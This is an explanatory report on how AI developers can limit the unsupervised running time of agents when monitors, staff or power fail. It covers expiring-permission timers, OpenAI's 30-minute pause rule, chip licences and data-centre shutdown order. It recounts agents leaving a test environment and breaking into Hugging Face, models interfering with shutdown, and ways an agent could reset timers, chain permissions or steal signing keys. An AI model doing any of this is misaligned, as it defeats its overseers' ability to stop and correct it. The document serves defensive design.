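The 30-minute delay that Carlucci and colleagues highlighted starts only when an agent's session ends, and some agents work on their own for hours or a whole day. If an agent does something harmful in the first minute of an eight-hour session, the review may come eight and a half hours later. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents would take about 80 actions in 30 minutes and nearly 1,400 in eight and a half hours. OpenAI's newer classifiers check text as the model produces it, so they should not have to wait for the session to end wherever the company uses them.

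Carlucci and colleagues list, as one hazard, an agent that works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. They therefore require that the delay in oversight be shorter than the system's "operational velocity" for any action that matters to safety. This wording compares a time with a speed, but a developer can make the requirement usable by comparing the delay with the time to harm.

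A review that arrives after 30 minutes is far too late for the agent with access to production, which could cause a serious failure in seven. For this kind of harm, the agent is effectively unsupervised all the time, even when the monitor is working perfectly. The delay matters much less for a single agent in the sealed environment, because 30 minutes is a small part of four days. With 200 copies, the review would arrive just as the tolerated risk ran out, leaving no time to respond.

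Carlucci and colleagues propose that when oversight falls behind, the company should slow the agent down or hold back its output until reviewers catch up. Slowing the agent delays any harm that depends on its actions, but also makes the agent less useful. Holding back output is less disruptive if nobody needs the work immediately.

### Two incidents

Real incidents give some idea of how long companies take to notice them. The most detailed dates for the break-in at Hugging Face come from *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai based partly on unnamed sources. OpenAI said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them. Srikumar and Nguyen mention the incident at Meta.

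| Incident | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | First attempt to leave the test environment | Around 9 July 2026 |
| | Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July |
| | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 16 July |
| | OpenAI staff find clues in the company's logs | 18 to 19 July |
| | The two companies first communicate about it | Around 20 July |
| | OpenAI publicly attributes the intrusion to its models | 21 July |
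| Meta's internal agent | Sensitive user and company data exposed for two hours | March 2026 |

Forlini dates the start of the attack to 9 July. The dates differ because they depend on what counts as the start, as the agents were trying to leave OpenAI's environment two days before they entered Hugging Face's. A safety case would have to specify in advance which of these events counted as unacceptable.

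If a break-in at another company counts as serious harm, the agents caused it in about two days. OpenAI's staff found the clues about nine days after the first attempt to leave, and by then Hugging Face had already dealt with the intrusion itself. Satter and colleagues report that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, which produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up.

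More data might not have helped. According to Singh, OpenAI's security responders had noticed the agents' message board weeks before the break-in and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. When the agents' activity later disrupted the service, the people leading the response didn't know about the board. They fixed the fault they could see, the evaluations resumed, and the agents set up another board. A developer that measures only how quickly an alert goes out will therefore underestimate its response delay, which also includes the time until the alert reaches someone who understands it and has the authority to stop the work.

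The two hours at Meta measure how long the exposure lasted before anyone caught it, not how long the agent took to cause it. Under a claim that ruled out any leak of user data, the unacceptable outcome had already occurred when the two hours began. A two-hour response time would have satisfied that claim only if the agent had needed more than two hours to expose the data.

Neither case shows how quickly an agent could do harm if it tried. The agents at Hugging Face were looking for answers to a test. Forlini reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said every destructive command the agent sent to the cloud was in a mode that only simulates the result. An agent trying to cause damage could have run those commands for real. Companies can also report only the incidents they have noticed, so the longest delays may be missing from the record.

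### Why METR's time horizon is not a clock for harm

METR, a research organisation that also investigated the Hugging Face incident, publishes a well-known measure of AI progress called the time horizon. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in about half of its attempts. It does not measure how long an agent can work safely alone, though it is easily mistaken for that.

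A model's time horizon is measured by how long a task would take a person. If a model with a ten-hour horizon can do a ten-hour task in 90 actions, at one action every 20 seconds, it finishes in half an hour. Someone who took the horizon to be the model's own running time would think there were nine and a half hours left.

The 50% success rate is also unsuitable for this purpose. A developer that tolerates a 1% chance of harm needs to know what tasks the model might complete once in 100 attempts, which may be much longer than those it completes half the time. A time horizon also doesn't account for the agent's permissions, how many copies are running or whether anyone can undo their actions. The agent in the example above would have the same time horizon in production and in the sealed environment, though its time to harm differs between them by a factor of more than 800.

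As a model's horizon grows, its time to harm is likely to shrink, because it can complete attacks that used to be beyond it. A developer can use the horizon to decide which routes to harm it has to take seriously. If an attack would take an expert three weeks and the model rarely completes anything that takes an expert a day, the developer can probably leave that attack for later. It still has to work out how fast the model could complete the others.

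### Can anyone put a number on it?

Carlucci and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that the risk from loss of control can be estimated reliably. Analysts usually estimate a risk by breaking a scenario into steps, assigning each step a probability and combining the results. This can work for cyber-attacks that people carry out with AI, because security researchers have a standard catalogue of the steps attackers take and decades of evidence about them. For loss of control, there is no agreed way to divide the pathways into steps and no past catastrophe from which to estimate a rate. Tests of whether a model is inclined to do harm are still too immature to supply the missing probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank the hazards they found, because estimates of likelihood and severity based on public information would seem more reliable than they were.

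The objection applies to much of the arithmetic in this section. Nobody has shown that one change in 100,000 is disastrous, or that an agent needs 10,000 hours to leave a sandbox. A developer that put such figures into a safety case without evidence would deserve the same criticism.

One possible reply is to stop estimating how likely the agent is to do harm and design for the worst it could do. Engineers often work this way. *Process Safety Time*, from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, advises that a safety system should respond quickly enough under worst-case conditions. The car industry uses the minimum time a fault could take to become hazardous, even if faults rarely develop that fast. Carlucci and colleagues themselves define a hazard as a state that leads to a loss when the surrounding conditions are at their worst. A developer taking this approach would also assume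 that the agent wants to cause harm, knows how, and begins the moment oversight is lost.

Suppose the company holds every code change from the agent in a queue for an hour before release, and the agent doesn't have permission to alter or bypass the queue. A change written after the monitor's last check can't reach customers for at least an hour, regardless of the agent's goals or how many copies are running. If the monitor was 30 minutes behind when it failed, some unchecked changes will have already spent half an hour in the queue, so the company must freeze the queue within 30 minutes of the failure. The company can calculate this limit without a historical rate of catastrophe or a measure of the model's inclinations.

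This approach still requires a list of the routes to harm. The queue covers code changes, but the agent might also send data out of the company or obtain a colleague's password, and each of those needs its own limit. The developer may miss a route, as OpenAI did in July when its agents left the test environment in a way it had not anticipated. The complaint that there is no agreed breakdown of pathways therefore still applies, but the developer now has to break down only what one agent could do with a known set of permissions, which is a much smaller job than listing every way humanity might lose control of AI.

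Designing for the worst case can also require a company to restrict useful work. If an agent has broad access, the worst case may occur within seconds, and the company would have to limit what the agent does to guard against intentions it probably doesn't have. Those limits may be reasonable for an agent that can reach customer data or model weights, but too strict for one that corrects spelling in a draft.

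The approach works best where the company can impose a delay that the agent can't shorten. The hour in the queue is such a delay, as long as the queue is secure. The four days in the sealed environment are an estimate of how long a search might take, and a better model or a lucky guess could end the search at once. So although the sealed environment is probably safer, the company has a firmer basis for claiming an hour in production than four days in the sealed environment.

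## What the system should do when its overseers cannot be reached

A developer often can't measure how long an agent would take to do harm, but it can decide what the agent does once nobody is watching. It can make the agent stop, let it continue with fewer permissions, or let it carry on to a defined end point. Older industries use all three responses, depending on what condition the machine can maintain without help.

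### Stopping, doing less and finishing

Stopping works best where the machine can halt at any moment and is harmless once stopped. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, allows a factory machine's emergency stop button either to cut power at once or to brake the machine under power and then cut it, because a powered brake may stop a heavy spinning part sooner. The machine restarts only after someone releases the button and then gives a separate start command. An AI agent also needs a separate command to restart, because if it resumed work as soon as its monitor came back, nobody would have reviewed what it did while the monitor was down.

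A stop button is no use if nobody is there to press it. An AI system that may lose its overseers therefore needs a stop that works like a train's dead man's handle, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go.

Because a drone can't simply switch off in flight, it follows a lost-link procedure when it has received no signal from its pilot for a set time. It abandons its mission and carries out a few preset actions. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, lets the operator choose among several, including holding position, returning to base and landing. The procedure ends when the pilot regains the link or the drone is on the ground. In American airspace, a drone can also transmit the code 7400 to alert air traffic controllers to the lost link.

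Reduced permissions are safe only while the remaining ones can't cause harm. A drone with 20 minutes of battery left that is 12 minutes from home can hover for at most eight minutes before turning back. A coding agent might still be allowed to read files and draft code, but not to release code or contact other services. The developer would then need to estimate the time to harm again for this smaller set of permissions, because the agent may still be able to look for a way out of its sandbox.

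A car on a motorway is usually safer if it keeps driving briefly instead of stopping at once. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The move to this condition can be triggered by a fault, a road the car's automation was not designed for, or a driver who doesn't respond. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the car first asks the driver to take over. If the driver does nothing, the car starts to bring itself to a halt, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request. The manoeuvre ends when the driver takes control or the car stops.

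An agent halfway through moving a customer database could likewise finish the current batch and stop. This is safe if the developer has fixed the end point in advance and the agent can reach it, without help, in less than the time to harm. The agent also has to understand its situation well enough to judge whether the end point is still a good idea. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

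### Permission that expires

All three responses need a trigger that works when the overseer has gone. Time-limited permission, which computer scientists call a lease, provides one:

1. The overseer, which may be a person or a monitoring program, gives the agent permission to act until a stated time.
2. A timer outside the agent's reach counts down to that time.
3. Before the timer runs out, the overseer checks the agent and issues a renewal, which resets the timer.
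4. If no renewal arrives, the timer expires and the permission lapses. The software that carries out the agent's actions starts to refuse them.
5. The agent stops, and it stays stopped until someone has reviewed the gap and granted a new permission.

Nobody has to notice the loss or send a command. In the worst case, the overseer disappears immediately after a renewal, and the agent has a whole renewal period left. If P is the renewal period and S is the time needed to stop, then

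unsupervised running time ≤ P + S.

If renewals are due every 10 minutes and stopping takes 2 minutes, the agent can run unsupervised for at most 12 minutes. The average is 7 minutes if oversight is equally likely to be lost at any point between renewals, but a safety case should use the 12-minute maximum.

The bound holds only if the period starts at the overseer's check. If a renewal takes three minutes to arrive and the timer starts on arrival, the agent can run for 15 minutes after the check. Gaps between checks also add to the unchecked time. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart on its frontier training runs and internal coding agents. If a monitor checked every 30 minutes but kept issuing ten-minute permissions in between, up to 42 minutes of work could go unchecked.

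The earlier sample claim for a coding agent allowed five minutes to reach a safe state. If the agent takes two minutes to stop, the company would need a renewal period of three minutes or less. Shorter periods require more renewal messages, and any of them could be lost even while the overseer is working normally. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 is lost this way, and a single missed renewal stops the agent.

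| Renewal period | Longest unsupervised run, with a 2-minute stop | False stops a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 32 minutes | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 12 minutes | 5 |
| 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 18 |
| 1 minute | 3 minutes | 53 |
| 10 seconds | 2 minutes 10 seconds | 315 |

Shortening the renewal period from ten minutes to one cuts the longest unsupervised run by three-quarters and makes false stops ten times as frequent. Shortening it again to ten seconds cuts the run by only another 50 seconds and makes false stops six times as frequent again. If every session loses two hours of work at each false stop, the company loses about 0.1% of its agents' time with a ten-minute period, 1% with one minute and 7% with ten seconds. Once the renewal period is shorter than the stopping time, the company would usually do better to shorten the stopping time.

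A needless halt wastes time and can also make staff less willing to issue or obey the next one. Carlucci and colleagues list this among the ways a safeguard can fail. Engineers who have lost an afternoon's work to a network fault may also lengthen the timer or switch it off.

A company can avoid most false stops by renewing the agent's permission more often than it has to. If each permission lasts ten minutes and the overseer sends a new one every five, the agent stops only after two renewals in a row fail. The bound stays at 12 minutes. If one renewal in 10,000 fails and the failures are unrelated, a false stop happens about once in 950 years. But failures are often related, because a network fault that lasts longer than ten minutes blocks every renewal during that time. The number of false stops then depends on how often the network has long faults, which the company can find in its records.

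The renewal must also depend on working oversight. A small program that sends renewals on a schedule may keep sending them for days after the monitor has crashed. A better design requires the monitor to pass a test before each renewal, for instance by correctly flagging a harmful action that the company planted in its input. A person asked to confirm renewals every few minutes would soon do it by reflex. The company could let the monitor renew every ten minutes and require an engineer to confirm once a shift, with a separate timer for each. With eight-hour shifts, the engineer's timer would limit how long the agent could run with only the monitor overseeing it.

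OpenAI's Control Room resembles a renewal timer, because the software running the model stores each permission only briefly and refuses all requests if Control Room is down. The Insider reports that this refusal applied to research on frontier models in November 2026 and that OpenAI was about to extend it to its other research. But a job keeps its permission until someone or something withdraws it. To cover the loss of a monitor, OpenAI would have to make each permission depend on a recent sign that the monitor is working.

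### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the 30-minute rule mentioned earlier, which the company adopted in August 2026. An alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams, who are "expected to pause the activity" if they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

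When OpenAI announced the rule, it required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools and a model at least as capable as its Sol model. For Astra, it required monitoring for any use with tools. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments that used tools.

Under this rule, no response counts as a refusal, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants the activity to continue. If work instead went on until someone decided to stop it, an engineer who was asleep would have the same effect as one who had looked and approved. Suppose a company gets 100 such alerts a year, two of them genuine, and one alert in 20 goes unread. If work continues by default, a genuine breach goes unattended about once every ten years. If work stops by default, the company avoids this but stops work needlessly about five times a year.

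As OpenAI words the rule, however, the people who are paged are also the ones who pause the activity. If none of them can be reached, the activity stops only if a machine pauses it. The automatic pause in OpenAI's September guidelines would do this.

The automatic part needs testing too. When a model in training reached the live internet in September, in the incident described earlier, a person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and there was confusion over whether it should stop. Someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later, five times as long as the August rule allows for a decision. The staff could be reached and had the means to stop the run, but they had no default that took effect while they decided.

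A company needs the 30-minute rule for when the monitor works but the people don't respond. It also needs a renewal timer for when the monitor itself has failed, because a failed monitor sends no alert.

### Slowing down, halting and auditing

Carlucci and colleagues' constraints on an agent that outpaces its overseers include slowing it down and holding back its output, as mentioned earlier. If the agent has already acted too fast and caused losses, the company has to halt it, audit everything it did in that period and repair the harm. The agent may resume only after the company has changed the design so that it can't outpace its overseers again.

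Slowing agents down works when oversight is slow, but not when it has failed. In the earlier example, 200 sessions produce 20 code changes a minute, and six reviewers who need two minutes per change can check three a minute. If the company slows the agents to 15% of normal speed, the reviewers can keep up. If there are no reviewers, the agents produce unchecked changes at any speed above zero.

Holding back output has a similar limit. The same 200 sessions would produce 4,800 changes during a four-hour outage, which would take the six reviewers almost 27 hours to check. None of that code would have reached a customer, but the disruption would continue for more than a day after the repair. If a renewal timer stopped the agents after 12 minutes, the reviewers could check the resulting 240 changes in 80 minutes.

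The requirement to halt and audit is also too narrow for oversight failures, because it applies only once losses have occurred. After an unmonitored period, the company doesn't know whether there were any losses until it has done the audit. It should therefore halt the agent as soon as oversight fails, and audit every unmonitored period.

In a separate set of constraints, Carlucci and colleagues require that no technical or operational dependency ever prevent an emergency shutdown or a return to an earlier version. If one does, the company has to remove it before the agent takes any more actions that matter to safety. If the agent causes losses while the company can't shut it down, the company should stop it by other means, such as cutting its network connection, revoking its passwords or shutting down the machines it runs on.

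### Where stopping fails

Stopping a system in the middle of an operation can itself cause damage. For example, an agent replacing a table of customer addresses might delete the old table and then lose its permission before it writes the new one. Carlucci and colleagues list this kind of corruption as a failure, along with halted programs that keep a shared resource locked so that nothing else can use it. The usual way to prevent the corruption is to write the new table first and then switch over in a single step that either completes or has no effect.

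Where that isn't possible, the developer can let the agent finish the step it has begun, but the time this takes counts as part of the stop. If the longest step takes 20 minutes, the 2-minute stop becomes 22 minutes, and the bound with a 10-minute renewal rises from 12 minutes to 32. A developer that allows this therefore has to limit the length of a single step. Something other than the agent has to enforce the limit, because an agent could otherwise keep itself running by starting one very long step.

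Work that the agent has handed to other programs may continue without it. The same list includes programs that keep running after the agent that started them has stopped, and passwords that still work after the company has withdrawn the permission behind them. As noted earlier, Control Room has the first of these problems. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has published neither independent test results for Control Room nor figures on how often it has stopped a job because of a false alert.

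Renewal timers can make the problem worse if agents grant permissions to one another. Suppose an agent renews a helper's permission every ten minutes, and the helper does the same for a helper of its own. The overseer disappears just after renewing the first agent. The first agent has ten minutes left, and just before they run out it gives its helper another ten. The helper does the same for the last program, which loses its permission after almost 30 minutes and stops within 32. In general, a chain of k programs can run for up to

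k × P + S.

The company can restore the 12-minute bound by requiring that no permission expire later than the one it came from. This rule must also cover work on other companies' computers, where the developer may be unable to enforce it.

Finally, a timer gives no protection against a system that can reset it. In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. In the generic company that Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed from public documents, coding agents can read their own safeguards' code and are technically able to try to change it. An agent might set the clock back, lengthen the time limit or obtain the key that signs the renewals. It might also act quickly before the timer stops it, which is easier if it can see how much time is left.

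The timer should therefore run on a separate machine, with a signing key that no agent can read. It should also be able to stop the agent without the agent's cooperation, because otherwise the agent could delay its shutdown indefinitely. OpenAI put Control Room's stop in the software that runs the models because, Raj reports, individual research jobs change too often and belong to too many teams to hold a critical safeguard. But an agent that took over the machine running that software might still be able to remove the stop.

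### Licences built into chips

Some researchers would put the timer in the chip itself. In 2024 Aarne, Fist and Withers made a general case for such mechanisms in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security. The same year, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, James Petrie proposed a specific design in which an AI chip works only while it has an up-to-date licence from a regulator. The chip checks the licence itself, so it doesn't need a permanent connection to the regulator.

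Petrie's main concerns were export controls and the unregulated training of dangerous models. A regulator with those aims might issue licences that last a month, which is too long to stop an agent that could do harm in seven minutes. To guard against a loss of oversight, the developer's own monitoring system would have to issue licences that last minutes. If a licence covered the whole chip, its expiry would also stop every job running there, including properly supervised ones.

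These proposals are still designs. Petrie thought that a firmware update, which changes a chip's built-in software, could add licensing to existing chips within about a year if they had certain common security features, and that Nvidia's H100 appeared to have them. Someone with physical access to the chip might defeat that version. Petrie's later *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small, independent checking circuits across each chip, so that an attacker would have to disable a great many. Each circuit generates a random number that a valid licence must match, so nobody can reuse an old licence.

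OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, has also asked for safety features in hardware, including real-time kill switches in AI clusters. According to TechRadar's *Future AI infrastructure will need kill switches built directly into the hardware*, he said that present safety work "assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware". A kill switch works only if someone uses it, whereas an expiring licence stops the chip if nobody acts.

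Nvidia opposes kill switches and back doors in its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit. An expiring licence creates at least two such weaknesses, because someone who stole the signing key could license any chip, and someone who blocked the licensing service could shut down every chip that depended on it.

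Central control is also a political problem, because whoever issues the licences can switch off other people's computers by withholding them. A hospital or a government abroad may not want to depend on an American regulator for permission to run its own machines. Designers could divide this power, for example by making each chip accept a licence signed by any two of three independent bodies. No single body could then license a chip or shut it down, and a thief would need two keys. If each body is unavailable 1% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, a chip would be unable to get a licence about 0.03% of the time. To be independent in practice, the bodies would need separate staff, networks and power supplies.

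## What happens when power or compute is lost

When a data centre loses grid power, batteries and then generators normally keep its computers running, and users notice nothing. If the backup also fails, each machine stops when its own supply runs out, so AI agents may keep running without oversight after their monitors have stopped.

### From battery to generator

The computers usually draw power through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which contains batteries. At Equinix's data centres, these batteries take over immediately, according to the company's *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2026* (2026). In a full grid outage, UPS batteries have to last only until a generator starts, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid.

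According to *Right-Sizing UPS Runtime for the Modern Data Center*, by the consultant jasonagee, the main standards require backup batteries to carry the critical load until the generators take over, with some margin, but leave the exact duration to the designer. In practice it ranges from about one minute to 30. Thirty minutes was the norm in 2010, and five is now common. Some designs put a small battery in each rack of computers. Analog Devices' *Smart Battery Backup for Uninterrupted Energy Part 1* describes a shared industry specification for a rack battery that lasts four minutes. In that time, the system must detect the power failure, save vital data and move its work elsewhere.

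Equinix says its generators start within seconds. *Runtime Optimization*, from the battery seller ZincFive, gives a more cautious figure of under 50 seconds, plus about ten seconds to transfer the load gradually. According to the generator maker Cummins, the American standard for emergency power, NFPA 110, requires equipment that lives depend on to have power within ten seconds. That includes a delay of about one second so that a flicker in the grid doesn't start the engine.

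The generators can then run for as long as they have fuel. Schneider Electric's *Data Center* lists the standard's classes, which range from five minutes to 48 hours without refuelling, plus a class for durations set by the user or another code. Equinix says its generators can power a whole site for days or weeks. In long outages, generators depend on fuel deliveries, and a grid failure can also disrupt the diesel supply.

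Data centres also switch to backup power when grid voltage dips only briefly. NERC found that some sites count these dips, typically switch to backup after three in a minute, and stay on it until staff reconnect them to the grid by hand. In July 2024 a faulty power line caused six dips in 82 seconds, none longer than a tenth of a second, and about 1,260 megawatts of data-centre load left the grid for hours. In July 2026 a single line fault in Virginia sent about 3,800 megawatts of load to on-site backup, according to PJM, the regional grid operator. A company that counts only blackouts will therefore underestimate how often it relies on its generators.

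### Cooling may fail first

Chillers and pumps usually have no battery supply, so they stop until the generators are running. ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency* (2025), a call for research from the engineering society that writes cooling standards, says air-cooled computers could typically run for at least a minute, and often several, before they had to slow down. Liquid-cooled servers working at full load slowed after about 30 seconds. Those measurements came from servers rated at 160 watts or less, and current servers produce far more heat.

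If the generators take a minute to start, a liquid-cooled server with five minutes of battery may have to slow down halfway through that minute, and cooling doesn't return as soon as the generators start. Davis and Bizo (2023), in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, point out that the cooling units may first have to restart, and find that designs with a large tank of coolant can last longer than those that pump liquid through plates on the chips. Like a reactor's owner, a developer therefore can't treat the battery's rating as the coping time.

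Overheating can affect oversight before anything switches off. The AI models that review an agent's work need powerful chips like the agent's, so they may slow down when it does. Meanwhile, programs the agent has already launched may still be running at full speed on ordinary air-cooled servers.

### How much of an AI site has backup?

The AI chips at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, one of the best-documented AI sites, have almost no backup power. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company chose the site for its reliable grid supply, which allowed it to leave out on-site generation, uninterruptible power supplies and duplicate power distribution for the chips. Microsoft says the site can achieve 99.99% availability, which would mean about 53 minutes of downtime a year. The site has energy storage, but its purpose is to smooth out the swings in demand that large computing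 jobs cause. The announcement doesn't specify what backup the network, data storage or monitoring systems have.

Atlanta can't be taken as typical of the industry, because other sites differ. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, a report from the data-centre research body Uptime Institute, write that companies built some large training sites quickly and with relatively little protection, in the style of cryptocurrency mines, though more recent evidence points towards sturdier designs. They consider the future of backup at AI sites very uncertain.

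Backup power systems can also fail. In one of the institute's surveys, 45% of operators with a recent damaging outage blamed power. In another, UPS failures were the most common cause of major power-related outages, followed by faults in the switches that change between supplies and in the generators.

If a site has no backup power for its AI chips, agents running there stop almost as soon as the power fails. This improves safety only if they don't restart somewhere else. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites so that it can move work between them. If software at a second site resumed an agent's task before the monitor there was ready, the agent would run unsupervised.

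### Stop the agents first and the monitors last

On 2 November 2023, the internet company Cloudflare lost much of its ability to monitor and change its live service, which kept running. *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage* (Prince, 2023) describes the failure of an Oregon data centre that Cloudflare rented from Flexential. The site lost one grid connection, and Flexential started its generators without telling Cloudflare. Almost three hours later an electrical fault cut off the remaining grid supply and all ten generators. The batteries should have lasted about ten minutes, but Cloudflare's equipment began to fail after four.

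Flexential employees told Cloudflare that somebody had to restart the generators by hand, that the building's access control system had no battery backup, and that the technician on duty had been in the job for a week. Flexential had not officially confirmed this account when Prince published it.

Cloudflare's worldwide network carried and protected customers' traffic throughout the outage. But many customers had trouble changing their settings for about six hours, and most had no raw logs for almost 41 hours. A fleet of AI agents in the same position would have worked for most of two days without a full record.

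Cloudflare had spread its most important services across three data centres, but some of them still depended on log-processing programs that ran only at the failed site. Engineers had tested what happened when each of the other two sites went down, but had never switched off the whole failed site. The company had deliberately left logging out of the three-site system because it thought delayed logs were acceptable. That is sensible for traffic statistics, but an AI developer that made the same choice for its agents' monitor could lose oversight of the agents before they stopped running.

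The identity service, which checks who each person or program is and what they may do, needs the same protection. If it fails early, engineers may be unable to log in to stop the agents, while agents that have already logged in keep running.

A safer shutdown follows this order:

1. The agents accept no new tasks, and finish or undo the step they are on.
2. The identity service withdraws their permissions, and the control software stops any programs they launched.
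3. The monitor checks the last actions and copies its records to another site.
4. The monitor shuts down, followed by the identity service and the network link that carries stop commands.

Software has to start this sequence, because a five-minute battery may be empty before an engineer has woken up and logged in.

Stopping the agents also saves battery power, much as reactor operators switch off less useful equipment to keep the rest running. Based on OpenAI's figure of 20% for monitoring, the agents use about five times as much power as their monitors. If both share a battery that lasts five minutes at full load and the agents stop after two, the remaining charge would run the monitors for another 18 minutes, ignoring cooling and other equipment. Unlike the equipment switched off at a reactor, the agents are also the source of the danger, which is a second reason to stop them.

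The calculation depends on how long the battery lasts. If it failed at 40% of its rated time, as Flexential's began to, it would run out just as the agents stopped, and the monitors would have no power to check the agents' final actions. Monitors should therefore have their own battery, which can be fairly small. If the shutdown sequence fails altogether, the renewal timers described earlier should still stop the agents.

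### When the AI stops but the work must continue

Halting is the wrong response for the model described earlier, which guards a hospital network. Suppose it sorts alerts from firewalls and other programs, and passes the serious ones to human analysts. Some healthcare organisations already use AI for this kind of sorting. If the model loses its hardware, the alerts keep coming but it can no longer sort them.

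The required duration is then how long staff or simpler software must do the sorting before the model is back and fit to use. Donnellan and colleagues report that only 55% of publicly reported outages ended within 12 hours. Outages that reach the news are probably longer than most, but a hospital should still plan for at least one change of shift.

How long the staff can cope depends on how quickly they work. If a alerts arrive each hour, staff can read s of them, and nobody should wait more than w hours for an answer, the queue becomes too long after

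T = w × s ÷ (a − s).

When s is at least as large as a, the queue doesn't grow, and the limit is how long people can work without a rest.

An imaginary hospital receives 50 alerts an hour and wants a person to read each within an hour. A practised analyst needs ten minutes per alert. A simple filter discards familiar false alarms, leaving 15 alerts an hour.

| Who does the work | Alerts arriving per hour | Alerts read per hour | Coping time |
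|---|---|---|---|
| Two practised analysts, no filter | 50 | 12 | 19 minutes |
| Two practised analysts and the filter | 15 | 12 | 4 hours |
| Two analysts out of practice, who need 15 minutes per alert, and the filter | 15 | 8 | 1 hour 9 minutes |
| Three practised analysts and the filter | 15 | 18 | Until they need relief |

The filter makes the largest difference, provided it doesn't run on the computers that have failed. A third analyst on call would help more than any amount of extra training for the first two. If attackers noticed the outage and raised the number of filtered alerts from 15 to 20 an hour, two practised analysts would cope for an hour and a half instead of four hours.

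The assumption that people slow down without practice has some support. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

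Pilots seem to lose some skills faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. The equivalent for a security analyst would be remembering how to open an alert but not how to tell whether it matters. The amount of skill lost may differ between jobs, so a hospital can measure its own by switching the model off for a shift and timing the staff.

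Analysts also need a map of the network, a list of the machines that patients depend on, and a record of what the model was investigating when it stopped. Practice won't help much if the only copy of this information is in the failed data centre. Cloudflare's Oregon site lost power again in March 2024. *Major data center power failure (again)* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman, 2024) reports that customers could change their settings again within seven minutes, without human intervention. The analytics that show which attacks a firewall is blocking took until later that day to return. Until then, a security team could have changed its defences but would have had trouble seeing which changes to make.

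### Starting again

Flexential restarted its generators about an hour after Cloudflare lost power, but Cloudflare's full recovery took more than a day and a half longer. The circuit breakers serving its equipment were faulty, and Flexential didn't have enough spares. By the time the power supply was reliable, Cloudflare's engineers had been working all day. Prince told most of them to rest until morning, accepting the delay because tired people might have made things worse.

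Several losses of power had left the machines in an unknown state, so the engineers then had to rebuild everything. The servers that hold the configuration took three hours. Each of the thousands of other servers took between ten minutes and two hours, and some had to wait for others to finish. Restarting the site after the second failure took about ten hours, far less than after the first.

An AI developer would face the same work and some extra hazards, including a queue of unfinished actions. When Cloudflare opened its backup site, requests that had been failing arrived all at once and overwhelmed it until engineers limited the rate. Hundreds of agents retrying their last step could likewise overwhelm a monitor that has just started. Queued actions may also be out of date. An agent might have queued the deletion of an unused server at 02:00, and by 06:00 staff might be using that server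 for emergency records.

Restoring a backup can undo a safety decision. If staff withdrew an agent's permission at 01:00 and the identity service restarts from a midnight copy, the agent gets its permission back. Passwords and security certificates can also expire during the outage and lock the monitor out. Engineers in a hurry may then issue emergency passwords that give broad access and forget to cancel them.

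The logs may also have gaps. Cloudflare never recovered some of the logs it should have sent to customers. If an agent's record is missing, reviewers have to compare files, accounts and permissions with a copy from before the outage, which takes much longer than reading a log.

A developer should therefore restart in roughly the reverse of the shutdown order, and let agents run again only when:

- the identity service holds the current permissions, and staff have cancelled any emergency passwords;
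- the monitor is working and has caught a harmful action that staff planted as a test;
- reviewers have accounted for everything the agents did while the monitor was down;
- staff have discarded or rechecked every queued action;
- a named person has approved the restart, beginning with a few agents.

The restoration time lasts until all these conditions hold. For the hospital, this means the analysts may have to keep sorting alerts for hours after power returns.

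### One outage, hour by hour

The company in the earlier sample claim runs up to 200 coding sessions and allows four hours for both restoration and review. In this invented outage, the agents work at one site, the monitor runs at a second and the identity service runs at a third. The monitoring site has a battery that lasts five minutes, and software sends the agents a stop command if no generator has taken over after one minute.

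| Time | What happens | Sub-claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The monitoring site loses grid power. The battery takes over and the monitor keeps working. | None yet, because oversight continues |
| 02:01 | No generator has started, so the software orders the agents to stop. | The agent reaches a safe state within five minutes |
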